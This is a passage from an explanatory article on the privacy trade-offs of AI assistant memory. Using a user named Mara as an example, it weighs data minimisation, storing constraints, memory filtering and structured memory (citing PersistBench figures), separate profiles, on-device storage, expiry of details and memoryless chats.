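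Mara's brother has rights as well. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so she can discuss his application with an assistant, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that stores what she wrote.

No data-protection authority seems to have published a decision in 2025 or 2026 specifically about the memory of AI assistants. For now, companies and users have to apply judgments about older technologies, along with general rules.

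### What each remedy gives up

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a purpose requires. An assistant that follows it doesn't ask about goals, or save the answers, just in case they prove useful. But nobody knows which goals will matter in two years, so the assistant may later lack information it needs. If it never asks Mara about her plans, for example, it can't take her plan to go into midwifery into account when she considers a car loan.

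The assistant could instead store a constraint without the goal behind it. "Avoid new monthly payments until 2030" would be enough to advise on the car loan and would reveal much less than "be a midwife within five years". "Suggest alcohol-free drinks" could reflect sobriety, pregnancy, religion or taste. But the assistant can help less if it knows only the constraint. It couldn't tell Mara about a bursary for midwifery students, and if she gave up on midwifery, it wouldn't know that the constraint no longer applied. Storing only the constraint makes most sense for sensitive goals, where the user should choose between the two wordings.

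Users can also hide a goal by phrasing a request impersonally. Dash and colleagues built software that rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about how to quit. In a small test of 36 requests, human annotators judged about nine in ten replies to the rewritten versions still useful. Rewriting works for a single question, but the request no longer shows whether the user wants to quit or is asking for somebody else.

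Another approach is to keep the goal but restrict when the model has access to it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another part to which they were irrelevant. The median failure rate among 18 models was 53 per cent, and rates ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for one version of Qwen3. The researchers chose difficult cases and counted a failure if any of three responses went wrong, so everyday rates are probably lower.

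The researchers then gave models only the memories that were close enough in meaning to the question. The strictest filter reduced irrelevant use of memories from 50 per cent to zero, but failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Having a language model select the memories reduced irrelevant use less, from 50 to 31 per cent, but failures to use relevant ones rose only from 19 to 27 per cent.

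In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that sorting memories under headings such as health, work and money reduced the use of irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points when a model could add its own headings. Failures to use relevant memories also fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 per cent. But the model still has access to every memory, and the method can fail when a memory belongs under several headings, as long-term goals often do. Becoming a midwife, for example, involves work, education and money.

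Fully separate profiles offer stronger protection because the model can't reveal information it never receives. If Mara used one profile for hospital business and another for her own plans, the assistant couldn't mention midwifery in a job application. But as with Claude's separate projects, it also couldn't use the goal to help her, for example by warning her that a new shift pattern would clash with her course.

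Storing goals on the user's own device would keep them out of the company's long-term records. But if the model runs on the company's servers, any goal the assistant uses still has to be sent there in the prompt. Running the model on the device avoids this, but usually means using a less capable model. Local storage can also increase the risk from people nearby. For someone planning a divorce, a spouse who shares her laptop may be a greater risk than the company.

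Letting guesses expire also limits how much an intruder, a court or a future owner of the company could obtain. The assistant has to keep the goals users have stated, but it could delete the surrounding details sooner. Mara's goal is still useful without the story about the woman in labour, who never agreed to be part of Mara's profile.

For some subjects, a session without memory is the best choice. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat neither uses nor updates memory, and it shows no ads. A person who wants to ask once about leaving a marriage can get an answer without adding to the assistant's memory. If she comes back a month later, though, she will have to explain her situation again.
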